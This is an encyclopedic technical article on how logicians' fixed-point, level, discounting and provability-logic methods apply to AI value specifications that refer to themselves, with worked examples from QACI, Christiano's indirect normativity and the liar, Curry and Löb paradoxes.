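# Fixed-point and revision semantics for value specifications that refer to themselves

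## How a value specification comes to mention itself

Fixed-point semantics and revision semantics are methods for assigning truth values to statements that refer to themselves. Logicians developed both from the 1970s onwards, mainly to handle the word "true", which allows sentences like "this sentence is not true" that lead to a contradiction whether we call them true or not true. The same difficulty can arise in plans for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers propose that an AI should pursue whatever a set of human-written formulas evaluates to. A formula in such a plan may mention the thing it helps to define.

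The *target* is what designers build the AI to pursue. It can be a predicate, Good(x), that separates good options from the rest, or a numerical score for every option. A *value specification* is the set of human-written clauses that define the target. Each *clause* is one line of the form "Good(x) if and only if ...". An *evaluation rule* is a procedure that assigns values to all the clauses, including those that mention the target.

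### Defining the target by a process

Nobody knows how to write down human values in full. In indirect specification, the designers instead describe a process, usually one in which people deliberate under good conditions, and define the target as the output of that process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a specification that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the designers need only point to the output accurately, without knowing what it is, because a sufficiently capable AI will develop a good model of human values anyway as part of its model of the world.

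*Indirect decision theory*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, presents the idea in its simplest form. Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then defines the value of an action in the same way. With this second definition, designers don't have to decide in advance how an AI should weigh consequences or what it should believe about the world, because the reflecting person can decide that too. Until the AI knows what the reflection would conclude, it acts on its best guess.

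### Christiano's emulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already turned the idea into a mathematical definition. Christiano did not think the definition adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

The discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post in which Christiano announced the work, describes how the definition works. H is a mathematical description of a particular human brain, given by a model that explains a set of neuroimaging data. T is an idealised computer with unlimited power. Hypothetically, H is given the use of T. H can create a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, thinks for as long as the problem takes, and then outputs a number. That number is the utility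 the AI tries to maximise.

The AI does not need to run this computation, only to reason about its likely result, as people do when they guess what a friend would decide. One commenter doubted that this would work. If the brain data were replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which a brute-force search could in principle recover the original, the definition would still pick out the same H. But an AI could no longer tell from the definition even that torturing people probably scores badly. Christiano had suggested that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask them, but the commenter found both implausible for a system with modest computing power. This dispute is about how to find a value that exists, whereas a specification that mentions itself may not define a value at all.

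In Christiano's proposal, the definition of the utility does not take the AI's actions as an input, so they can affect the utility only if the deliberation inside the definition considers the AI or the world in which it acts. The thread allows for this, since the inner process may simulate the original AI before it outputs the number that serves as the utility. The utility then depends on the AI's actions, which themselves depend on the utility. Commenters disagreed about whether the people inside the definition should ever let the outer AI into it in this way.

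### QACI, from question to score

Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, plans to write a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and to build an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Its best candidate for the goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics. QACI aims to define, in pure mathematics, what a certain person would have answered if the computer in front of them had held a different question. The answer is then used to score actions.

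1. Store a long, unique string of bits, the question blob, on a person's computer. Prepare two very large observation strings as well, one before the question blob exists and one after it but before the AI starts. These are to contain things like an explanation of the whole plan with its mathematics, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.
2. Consider every possible starting state of the universe, and within each the programs that can find the three strings in some later state. Give more weight to simpler and faster programs, and require the second observation to lie in the future of the question.
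3. Swap the question blob for another text of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" with zeros to fill the remaining space. The result is a counterfactual world in which the person finds that request.
4. Search the future of the counterfactual world for an answer that carries a cryptographic signature. This yields a distribution over answer texts, with preference for answers that appear soon after the question.
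5. Read each answer text as mathematics, supply it with the contextual variables it may need, and obtain a scoring function, which gives every action open to the AI a number.
6. Combine the scoring functions by weight, across all answers and all hypotheses about where the question lies. A simple average would do, though Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would blunt threats between scoring functions.
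7. Hand the AI the definition of the combined function, here called Score. The AI returns a single action that it guesses to have a high score, and the designers execute that action.

The evaluator turns text into mathematics. For any countable set X, it takes a text and returns the one-element set {x} if the text parses and evaluates properly to an element x of X. Otherwise it returns the empty set, ∅. If X is the natural numbers, "2 + 3" gives {5}, while "2 +" and "banana" both give ∅. An answer that gives ∅ contributes no scoring function, and the remaining answers share its weight.

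The text must denote a function that takes inputs and returns a scoring function, rather than a scoring function itself. The construction passes it the question, the observations, the hypothesis about the universe and the location of the question within that universe. The answer counts towards a particular scoring function only if it returns exactly that function when given those inputs. The construction includes the location so that an answer can call the query procedure again. Someone who needs more than one sitting (a week, say) can then return an expression that amounts to "put these notes to another copy of me and evaluate the reply". A long deliberation can therefore consist of a large network of such calls, which is intended to have no cycles.

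### An answer that names the score

Leake and Persson do not discuss an answer that names the overall score. Nor do they fix the formal language in which people are to write, and whether such an answer is possible depends on that choice. The language has to be rich. It must describe universes and sums over universes, and it needs a name for the evaluator, since otherwise nobody could write the nested calls. But Score is itself a finite expression built from the same ingredients. A person in the interval could reconstruct it, or copy it from the first observation string if the designers have put the mathematics of the plan there, and then write:

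Give action a the value 1 if Score(a) is below 0.5, and the value 0 otherwise.

Score depends on whatever answer the person leaves on the computer, and that answer depends on Score. The specification therefore mentions itself without having to quote itself, much as a sentence on a blackboard can be about "the sentence on this blackboard".

Suppose that this answer carries a tenth of the weight and that Score is a simple average. Take an action to which the other answers give 0.5 on average, so that they contribute 0.45 to the total. Then

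Score(a) = 0.45 + 0.1 × (1 if Score(a) < 0.5, otherwise 0).

The right-hand side is 0.55 if Score(a) is below 0.5 and 0.45 otherwise, so no number satisfies the equation. An answer with little weight can therefore leave the score undefined, but only for actions that the other answers place near the threshold (here, by contributing at least 0.4 and less than 0.5).

Returning ∅ for the offending text would treat a meaningful text as meaningless. Without that text, the remaining answers give the action a score of exactly 0.5. The text then has a definite value of 0 for the action, and the same goes for every other action. The diagonal argument, which Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski made famous in the 1930s, extends this from one example to every evaluator of a certain kind.

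A simpler way to create a circular specification does not involve Score. The person answers the standard question with "whatever the answer to the standard question evaluates to". Any scoring function would fit this answer.

### Harmless and troublesome mention

A clause is not faulty just because it mentions the target. Suppose a specification contains the clauses "Good(x) if and only if x cures the patient" and "Good(y) if and only if Good(x)". The second clause mentions the target, but medical facts determine whether x is good, and that determines whether y is good. Both clauses are *grounded*, which means that facts not involving the target determine their values, either directly or through other clauses. People who write specifications will often want clauses like the second, for instance to give two equivalent plans the same verdict without judging each from scratch.

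A *liar clause* has the form "Good(x) if and only if not Good(x)". Whether we call x good or not good, the clause implies the opposite, so neither answer is consistent. The answer with the 0.5 threshold is a numerical version of this. A *truth-teller clause* has the form "Good(x) if and only if Good(x)". Both answers are consistent with it, and nothing determines which to choose. The lazy reply to the standard question is of this type.

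The *Curry clause*, named after the logician Haskell Curry, is less familiar and in a way worse. It has the form "Good(x) if and only if (if Good(x), then q)", where q is any claim. Suppose that x is not good. In classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true, so "if Good(x), then q" holds, and the clause makes x good, which contradicts the supposition. So x must be good. The conditional must then hold too, and q follows. If q is "the AI should take over the electricity grid", the clause would seem to prove it without any other premise. The clause contains no "not", so a ban on negation would not exclude it.

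A *fixed point* is an assignment of values that the clauses return unchanged when someone evaluates them under it. In the two-valued setting, counting fixed points separates the cases:

| Specification | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| the two grounded clauses for x and y | one |
| liar clause | none |
| truth-teller clause | two |
| Curry clause, q true | one |
| Curry clause, q false | none |

A reviewer cannot always catch the bad cases by reading clauses one at a time. "Good(x) if and only if Good(y)" and "Good(y) if and only if not Good(x)" each look harmless, but together they have no fixed point. Two people could write them in separate deliberations without either appearing to make a mistake. Facts outside the specification can also matter. "Good(x) if and only if the last clause in the file does not make x good" is fine in most files, but it is a liar clause if it comes last.

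A clause has a *gap* when an evaluation rule assigns it no value. The ∅ in QACI is a gap in this sense, but it doesn't identify why the value is missing, since a typing error produces it just as a paradox might.

### Formulas and programs

A formula has its truth value, if it has one, whether or not anybody computes it, but a program must run to produce a result. If a program computes its result by calling itself and returning the opposite, each call makes another until the computer runs out of the memory it reserves for unfinished calls (a stack overflow). On an idealised machine, the calls continue for ever. A program that calls itself and returns the result unchanged behaves in the same way. Running the two programs therefore hides an important difference between the corresponding formulas, which is that the liar formula has no solution and the truth-teller formula has two.

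Christiano's proposal is vulnerable to the program version of the problem, since T is a computer and H might hang it. The thread under *formalizing value extrapolation* quotes his warning that a complete safety net against infinite loops would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. A partial net is easy, since H can stop anything that takes longer than, say, a million years. But the design is also meant to allow subroutines that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, which a limit on everything would forbid. One commenter suggested keeping the limit and giving T an instruction that reports, in a single step, whether a given program ever halts. This oracle would handle infinite loops in ordinary programs but not in programs that consult the oracle, which H could write.

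QACI uses both kinds of object. Leake and Persson require the programs that locate strings in the universe to halt on every input, but the final answer only has to denote a scoring function. That function may be uncomputable, and the AI makes guesses about it. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on how agents might reach agreements without communicating, points out that agents who write out arguments or proofs about each other avoid the stack overflows that nested simulations run into. An AI that reasons about a definition in which it appears can likewise avoid running itself inside itself. This prevents endless computation, but it does not give a value to the liar clause, which has none even though it is quick to read.

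### Constitutions for language models

Self-mention also occurs in documents that nobody evaluates formally. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude language models on a written constitution, and the January 2026 version includes instructions for interpreting the constitution itself. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on the wording, Anthropic's stated reasons and Claude's understanding of what Anthropic intends. The right reading of a passage thus depends on the right reading of the whole document, which depends in turn on how its passages are read. Anthropic also expects to revise the document and asks Claude models for comments on it, so models trained on one version can influence the next. Judges have long worked with this kind of circularity, and it usually causes no difficulty. Where a formal evaluator would return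 {x} or ∅, a reader settles on an interpretation by judgement, and two careful readers may settle on different ones.

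## Why no evaluation rule can settle every clause

No evaluation rule can take every possible set of clauses, call each option either good or not good, and make all the clauses in the set come out correct. The seven *test clauses* below show why, and they also help tell less ambitious rules apart. In them, p is a true statement ("the bridge will carry the load"), q is a false one ("0 = 1"), and "iff" means "if and only if".

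| | Clause | Verdict in two-valued logic |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Good(a) iff p | good |
| (b) | Good(b) iff Good(a) | good |
| (c) | Good(c) iff not Good(c) | neither verdict fits |
| (d) | Good(d) iff Good(d) | both verdicts fit |
| (e) | Good(e) iff (if Good(e), then q) | neither verdict fits |
| (f) | Good(f) iff (Good(a) or Good(c)) | good, whichever verdict c gets |
| (g) | Good(g) iff (Good(c) or not Good(c)) | good, whichever verdict c gets |

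Any sensible rule should get a and b right. Clauses (f) and (g) test how far the liar clause, (c), affects the evaluation of other options. Option a is good, which is enough to make f good regardless of c. Option g has no such independent support and is good only by *excluded middle*, the law that every claim either holds or does not. Someone could reasonably insist that a rule get f right and not care much about g.

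In two-valued logic, the list as a whole has no valid assignment, because an assignment must fit every clause and none fits (c). Dismissing (c) as meaningless may make f meaningless too. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, the logician Saul Kripke (1975) remarked that if a liar sentence were meaningless, then presumably any compound containing it would be too, even "snow is white" joined to it by "or".

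### What one author can prove

Each verdict on c implies the opposite one. By excluded middle, c is either good or not good, and in either case it is both, which is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) labels the logical steps that lead to this contradiction.

In classical logic, any claim follows from a contradiction, a principle called *explosion*. Since Good(c) holds, "Good(c) or r" holds for any claim r, such as "it is good to delete the archive". Since not Good(c) also holds, r must hold. The same steps prove "not r". An AI that looked for proofs about what is good could therefore find one for and one against every option, and its behaviour would depend on which it found first.

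Giving up excluded middle does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose Good(c). Not Good(c) follows, so we may conclude not Good(c) by *reductio*, the rule that a claim which implies its own denial is false. Clause (c) then gives Good(c), a contradiction. An evaluation rule that leaves c without a value therefore has to restrict *reductio* as well.

The Curry clause causes trouble even for someone who rejects the classical rule that a conditional with a false first half is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) has a derivation that works for clause (e) without any truth table for "if":

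1. Suppose Good(e).
2. By clause (e), if Good(e), then q.
3. From lines 1 and 2, q.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive q from the supposition, so we may drop the supposition and keep the conditional: if Good(e), then q.
5. By clause (e), Good(e).
6. From lines 4 and 5, q.

The argument uses modus ponens (from "if A, then B" and A, infer B), conditional proof at line 4, and *contraction*, the rule that lets an argument use one supposition twice. It uses line 1 to derive line 2 and again to derive line 3.

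The philosopher Arthur Prior noticed in 1955 that Russell's paradox, the set-theoretic counterpart of the liar, has the same structure as Curry's. The same comparison works here, since replacing "if …, then q" with "not" turns line 4 into a use of reductio and line 6 into a use of explosion. A designer who repairs only the logic of "not" can therefore still face a paradox that uses a conditional.

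Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic is an example. It can give c the value ½, since "not" turns ½ into ½, and it can give e the value ½ too. But Moh Shaw-Kwei showed in 1954 that a doubled conditional still causes trouble:

Good(h) iff (if Good(h), then (if Good(h), then q)).

In this logic, a conditional has the value 1 when its second part is at least as high as its first, and otherwise its value is 1 minus the difference. Let q be 0. If h is ½, the inner conditional is ½ and the outer one is 1, so h cannot be ½. The values 1 and 0 also fail, because 1 leads to 0 and 0 leads to 1.

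Suppose one of many contributors wants the AI to choose option z, and writes the Curry clause (e) with "Good(z)" as q. If the other clauses make z not good, the specification becomes contradictory and someone may notice. If they leave z open, there is no contradiction to notice. For example, the clause for z may be a truth-teller, which by itself allows either verdict. Adding clause (e) then leaves only one consistent assignment, in which both e and z are good. The specification passes a consistency check, and the contributor gets what they wanted.

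Letting clauses mention only what the AI *knows* to be good doesn't help. Take the clause Good(k) iff (if the AI knows that k is good, then q). If the AI knows that k is good, then k is good, and q follows as before. This proves the conditional in parentheses, so by the clause, k is good. An AI that can follow this proof knows that k is good, so q follows unconditionally. This is a form of the paradox of the Knower. Its only assumptions about knowledge are that what the AI knows is true and that the AI knows what it can prove.

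### Loops and endless chains

The Curry argument also works when two authors each write half of the clause. In a hospital's specification, one author writes that a triage protocol is good iff a certain training scheme is good, because the hospital would adopt both or neither. Another author, worried about crowding, writes that the training scheme is good iff this conditional holds: if the protocol is good, then the hospital has spare beds. Suppose the protocol is good. Then the scheme is good, so the conditional holds, and the hospital has spare beds. This proves the conditional without assuming that the protocol is good, so the scheme is good. The protocol is therefore good too, and the hospital has spare beds, even though nobody has checked. If the hospital is full, no assignment satisfies both clauses.

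A liar loop can have any number of clauses. Suppose the clauses form a ring, and each one either copies or reverses the verdict on the next clause. If the number of reversals is odd, no assignment of verdicts satisfies every clause, while an even number leaves two assignments that do.

A program could search the file for rings, but it would miss a construction due to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose a review board meets every day forever, and each day it adds one option with the clause "today's option is good iff no later day's option is good". If Monday's option is good, then no later option is good, including Tuesday's. But then no option after Tuesday's is good, so Tuesday's clause makes Tuesday's option good, which is a contradiction. Monday's option is therefore not good, and the same reasoning applies to every other day's. But if no option is ever good, Monday's clause makes Monday's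 option good. The program would find no ring because no clause refers back to an earlier one, though philosophers still argue about whether the series involves hidden self-reference.

If the board stops meeting, the difficulty disappears, because the last option has no later options after it, so it is good and the others are not. Endless deference can also leave the verdict open. In a sequence that Kripke describes, each sentence states that the next is true, and the sentences can consistently be all true or all false. QACI's designers intend its network of calls to have no cycles, but every chain of calls must also end.

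### Self-reference without a name

Designers might still hope to ban the liar clause by forbidding authors to name an option in its own clause. The *diagonal lemma* rules this out for any language with a modest amount of arithmetic. Give every text in the language a code number, and write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of A. For every formula A(x) with one variable, there is then a sentence D such that the theory proves

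D iff A(⌜D⌝).

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* turns on a single operation, which is to write a number into a formula:

1. Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the text that results when we write the number n in place of the variable in formula number m. This is a purely mechanical operation, so the language of arithmetic can describe it.
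2. Given A(x), form a new formula B(x): "A holds of sub(x, x)".
3. B(x) has a code number of its own. Call it k, and let D be B(k), which is the sentence "A holds of sub(k, k)".
4. To find sub(k, k), write k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so the result is B(k), which is D. Hence D holds iff A holds of ⌜D⌝.

For example, let A(x) be "option number x is not good", and suppose B(x) has the number 57. Then D is the sentence "the option whose number we get by writing 57 into formula 57 is not good". D doesn't name itself or use the word "this", but the calculation it describes gives D's own code number. A version of the lemma for two formulas yields a pair of sentences, each about the other, so a ban on visible loops of reference fails as well.

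This makes it hard to dismiss self-reference as a trick or an abuse of language. Kurt Gödel showed, in Kripke's words, that such sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself", and QACI's language needs far more than arithmetic.

### Tarski's theorem for "Good"

Suppose that authors may use any sentence A of the language as the right-hand side of a clause, and that this clause is the one for option number ⌜A⌝. An assignment that fits all the clauses must satisfy

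Good(⌜A⌝) iff A, for every sentence A.

Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not Good(x)". It supplies a sentence D such that D iff not Good(⌜D⌝). But the clause for D requires Good(⌜D⌝) iff D. Putting the two together,

Good(⌜D⌝) iff not Good(⌜D⌝).

This is clause (c) again, so no assignment of yes and no fits every clause. Alfred Tarski proved the theorem in 1933 with "true" in place of "Good". He explained the reasoning to a wider audience in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), where he counted a definition of truth as adequate only if it implied every equivalence of the form "X is true if, and only if, p", where X names the sentence p. If a language could define its own truth predicate, those equivalences would include one for a liar sentence.

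The theorem shows that no two-valued rule can handle every specification people might write. Some specifications cause no problem, such as a file containing only clauses (a) and (b).

Adding a third output, like QACI's ∅, does not let an evaluator be correct about every text in a language that can describe the evaluator. By the diagonal lemma, that language contains a text equivalent to "1 if the evaluator does not return {1} for this text, otherwise 0". If the evaluator returns {1}, the text's value is 0, and if it returns {0} or ∅, the value is 1, so all three outputs are wrong. The *Liar Paradox* entry draws the corresponding distinction between "this sentence is false" and "this sentence is not true". Allowing sentences to be neither true nor false offers an answer to the first, but "not true" covers those sentences too.

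### The assumptions behind the proof

Tarski identified two essential assumptions. The language contains names for its own expressions and a truth predicate for its own sentences, and the ordinary laws of logic hold. He thought it superfluous to dwell on the consequences of changing logic, so he gave up the first. Later writers have been less reluctant, and a finer list shows how much room they have:

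| Assumption | Its use in the proof | Rules that drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors may mention Good anywhere | "not Good(x)" goes into the lemma | levels, guarded mentions |
| The language can describe its own texts | the substitution step | very few, since ordinary arithmetic would have to go |
| A clause is an equivalence, which we may use in both directions | each of the two cases | rule-based semantics, which treats a clause as a rule for deriving its left-hand side |
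| Good has the same value on both sides of a clause | combining the lemma with the clause for D | revision sequences |
| Every option gets a plain yes or a plain no | excluded middle | least fixed points (gaps), graded values, probabilities |
| We may reason by cases, join two conclusions and reuse a supposition | deriving the contradiction | various non-classical logics |

The table omits explosion because the proof reaches its contradiction without it. Some logicians, Graham Priest among them, accept the contradiction and drop explosion instead, so that the liar sentence can be both true and not true without implying every other sentence. This may be a reasonable theory of truth, but it seems less promising as a guide to action, because an AI that learns that c is both good and not good still doesn't know whether to do c.

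### Levels

The oldest remedy is to split the language. Tarski distinguished the *object language*, whose sentences we want to call true or false, from the *metalanguage* in which we do so. The object language has no truth predicate for its own sentences. The metalanguage contains the whole object language and adds that predicate. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on. Each language must be "essentially richer" in its logic than the one below, since otherwise we could reinterpret the upper language inside the lower one and reconstruct the liar paradox there.

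In a value specification, Good becomes a series of predicates, Good₁, Good₂ and so on. Clauses for Good₁ may mention only ordinary facts, and clauses for each later predicate may also mention the predicates before it. An evaluator computes the verdicts for Good₁ from the facts, then those for Good₂, and so on. Each step uses only the facts and verdicts already computed, so exactly one assignment of verdicts fits the clauses.

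Clause (a) belongs to level 1 and clause (b) to level 2, and both come out good. Nobody can write (c), (d) or (e) in this language, because each would have to be at a higher level than its own. Clauses (f) and (g) mention c, so they can't be written either, even though a alone would be enough to make f good. An author can write a different clause from (c), "Good₂(c) iff not Good₁(c)", which is harmless because c has no clause at level 1, so it isn't good there and is therefore good at level 2.

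The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a similar ordering in a plan to combine a person's many partial preferences into one utility function. People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, and each may refer only to meta-preferences below itself. Evaluation therefore starts with the highest meta-preferences, the reverse of Tarski's order, because nothing above them can change their weight. The results then adjust the weights further down. A high position doesn't imply a large weight, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

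Armstrong gives examples of what can go wrong without such an ordering. The preference "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could increase its own weight, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and could reduce its own. These are rough numerical analogues of the truth-teller and the liar. Armstrong leaves some contradictory self-referring preferences out of the combined function. He expects the formal cases to be handled by some form of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to claims of logic and mathematics. He worries more about people who reject values because someone has imposed them.

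Using levels complicates a specification and limits what it can say. Even "it is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different truth predicates. A clause also cannot refer to all the levels at once, because "Good(c) iff c is not good at any level" would recreate the liar paradox. This rules out some ordinary requests, such as "never do anything that any review, at any level, would condemn". A hierarchy with a lowest level also excludes the board that meets for ever, because each day's clause would have to be at a higher level than all the later ones. But Kripke pointed out that standard theorems also allow an endless descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next.

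### Loops that depend on the facts

More basically, authors may not know which level they need. Whether a sentence refers to itself can depend on its position. A clause about the last clause in the file, for example, refers to itself only if it comes last. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined someone writing "the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101.

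In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we could check this ordinary remark by going through the assertions one at a time. But suppose that half of them are true and half false, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, both statements are true iff they are false, and neither man need know this. Kripke concluded that no inspection of the words or their meaning could separate the paradoxical statements from the rest. He added a story about Bertrand Russell, who once asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and who considered Moore's "no" the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. If Russell was right about everything else Moore had said, he had missed that the "no" was paradoxical rather than false.

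The same thing can happen in a specification. Team A contributes one option, an audit of team B's work, which is good iff most of team B's options are not good. Team B contributes eleven options, one of which is to adopt everything team A proposes. That option is good iff all of team A's options are good. Of the other ten, five are good, four are not, and the last is a building that is good iff the ground under it is firm.

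If the ground is firm, at most five of team B's eleven options fail to be good, so the audit is not good, and neither is adopting team A's proposals. If the ground is soft, ten of the options split evenly between good and not good, and the eleventh determines the majority. The audit is then good iff adopting team A's proposals is not good, while adopting them is good iff the audit is good. These two conditions form a liar loop, and finding it requires a soil sample.

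The two clauses refer to each other whatever the ground is like, so a reviewer who assigns levels in advance must reject at least one of them, even though the pair has a clear answer on firm ground. Waiting for the soil sample lets the reviewer keep the clauses when they are harmless, but then the reviewer cannot promise the teams beforehand that their clauses will have values.

Jones couldn't deliberately choose a suitable level. Nixon may have said that his former counsel John Dean was a liar, and the level of that remark would depend on what Dean said, and so on. Kripke gives a harder case in which Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. Each means to include the other's statement, but no assignment of fixed levels lets both do so. Yet the truth values are often obvious. If Dean has said something true about Watergate elsewhere, Nixon's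 statement is false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's statement is true.

Armstrong's ordering has the same weakness. Someone may want to give less weight to any preference they picked up under social pressure. Whether that meta-preference applies to itself depends on how they came by it, which they may never have known. One of Armstrong's examples, "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", applies to itself only if it counts as simple under the designers' measure of simplicity.

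Fixing levels in advance removes the risk of paradox. But Kripke thought that a statement's level should depend on what the people it is about have actually said, and that anyone who allows this must also allow risky statements. His theory allows them by leaving some without a truth value.

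## Restricting mentions so that exactly one solution exists

Levels prevent paradox by banning loops. *Guarded mention* is a milder restriction: an author may mention the target in a clause that helps define it, but only inside an operator that weakens the mention enough to leave exactly one fixed point. A discount on future rewards works this way for numerical scores, and the phrase "it is provable that" can too for yes-or-no verdicts.

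### Discounting

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from there on. The *Bellman equation* defines this value through the values of later states:

value of a state = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state.

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state can depend on itself because the program may return to that state. Suppose a program stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The state's value V then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10.

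The equation v = 1 + 0.9v has exactly one solution, v = 10. If we put a guess of 0 into the right-hand side and repeat with each result, we get 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, up towards 10. A guess of 100 leads to 91, 82.9 and so on, down towards 10. Each step multiplies the distance between two guesses by 0.9. A step leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would have to stay the same distance apart, which is impossible. Such an operation is a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025) relies on this for planning problems in which decisions can lead back to an earlier position.

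Without the discount, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no number satisfies because the rewards add up without limit. If the reward is 0, the equation is V = V, and, as *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) notes, every real number solves it. The first equation is analogous to the liar and the second to the truth-teller. Letting the program leave the loop does not guarantee a unique solution either. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), staying in either of two states costs 0 and switching costs 1, and any two values that differ by at most 1 satisfy the equations.

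An extra solution can lead to a bad decision. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) examines a method for training programs on rule-based tasks that discounts only in some states. In the paper's example, one action completes the task and has the value 1, while the other leads to a dead end with the equation V = V. The dead end's true value is 0, but 2 also satisfies the equation, and a program that settled on 2 would choose the dead end. Designers can make the solution unique by setting the value to 0 wherever the program is trapped and can never earn a reward, but this requires knowing where those traps are.

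A low weight is not the same as a discount. In the QACI example, the answer that mentioned Score had only a tenth of the weight, yet the equation had no solution, because the smallest change in Score across the threshold of 0.5 moved the total by 0.1. Suppose the answer had given each action the value 1 − Score(a) instead. The equation would be

Score(a) = 0.45 + 0.1 × (1 − Score(a)),

and its only solution is 0.5. A change in Score now produces a change a tenth as large on the right-hand side, so the operation is a contraction.

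The discount also changes what the author asked for. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of its full value, which is wrong for someone who cares equally about every year. The discounted truth-teller, V = 0.9V, has 0 as its only solution, however good or bad the option is.

### Guarding with provability

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □A for "PA proves A". A proof is a finite text that obeys mechanical rules, so the language of arithmetic can describe provability, although Tarski's theorem prevents it from describing truth. Authors may now mention Good only inside □, and the three troublesome clauses become:

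- (c) Good(c) iff not □Good(c)
- (d) Good(d) iff □Good(d)
- (e) Good(e) iff (if □Good(e), then q)

*Provability logic*, or GL, is a logic of what theories such as PA can prove about their own provability. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved its fixed-point theorem in 1975. Let A(p) be a formula in which the letter p occurs only inside □. Then there is a formula B, which does not contain p or any letter that A(p) lacks, such that GL proves

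B iff A(B).

B is also unique, in the sense that if GL proves "C iff A(C)" for some other formula C, it also proves "B iff C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* concludes that self-reference is not really necessary here, since B has the required property without mentioning itself. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* proves a version for several clauses at once, so a loop of clauses by different authors also has exactly one solution, as long as every mention is within the scope of a □.

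If a clause contains no other undetermined letters, a short procedure finds its verdict:

1. At level 0, count every statement of the form □A as true.
2. At each later level, count □A as true if A came out true at all lower levels.
3. Use this to work out the right-hand side of the clause, which gives the verdict at that level.
4. Continue until the verdict stops changing. With a single □, this happens by level 1.

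With q false, the three clauses give:

| Level | □Good(c) | Good(c) | □Good(d) | Good(d) | □Good(e) | Good(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | false | true |

All three options count as good. At level 0 everything counts as provable, as it would in an inconsistent theory. Higher levels correspond to theories that prove falsehoods about their own consistency in less and less direct ways. If PA is *sound*, meaning it proves only truths, it has none of these defects, and the verdict that persists is correct.

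PA can prove that an option is good only if the option is good at every level. Option d is good at every level, but c and e are not good at level 0, so PA cannot prove that either is good. Option c is good precisely because PA cannot prove that it is. The clauses for c and e are both equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

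For an arbitrary claim q, clause (e) is equivalent to "if PA proves q, then q". This holds for every q if PA is sound, and it lends q no support. The contributor who got option z approved with a Curry clause can no longer do so.

Discounts and provability have a common structure. Milius and Litak (2016), in *Guard Your Daggers and Traces*, describe guarded definitions with an operator called "later". In one of their models, the operator multiplies all distances by a number below 1, and Banach's theorem gives the unique solution. In another, it gives each level access only to the level before, so the solution is built one level at a time. The proofs are linked too, since *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2012) derives a form of Banach's theorem using a rule named after Löb.

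### Why the truth-teller comes out good

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, as in clause (d). Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. *Löb's theorem* states that if PA proves "if □A, then A", then PA proves A. The proof starts from the theorem's hypothesis and uses a guarded Curry clause.

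1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B iff (if □B, then A)".
2. If PA proves B, it also proves "if □B, then A". It proves □B as well, since it can verify the proof of B. So it proves A.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if □B, then □A".
4. Together with the supposition, this gives a proof in PA of "if □B, then A".
5. That is the right-hand side for B, so PA proves B.
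6. PA therefore proves □B, and by step 4 it proves A.

The conclusion here depends on a proof of "if □A, then A", whereas the Curry argument needed no premise about q. PA has no such proof for most sentences, but clause (d) supplies one directly, so PA proves that d is good.

Löb's theorem implies that a clause such as "the merger is good iff it is provable that the merger is good" classifies the merger as good whatever it would do. A reviewer who does not know the theorem may well take the clause for a safeguard, because it looks like a demanding standard of evidence.

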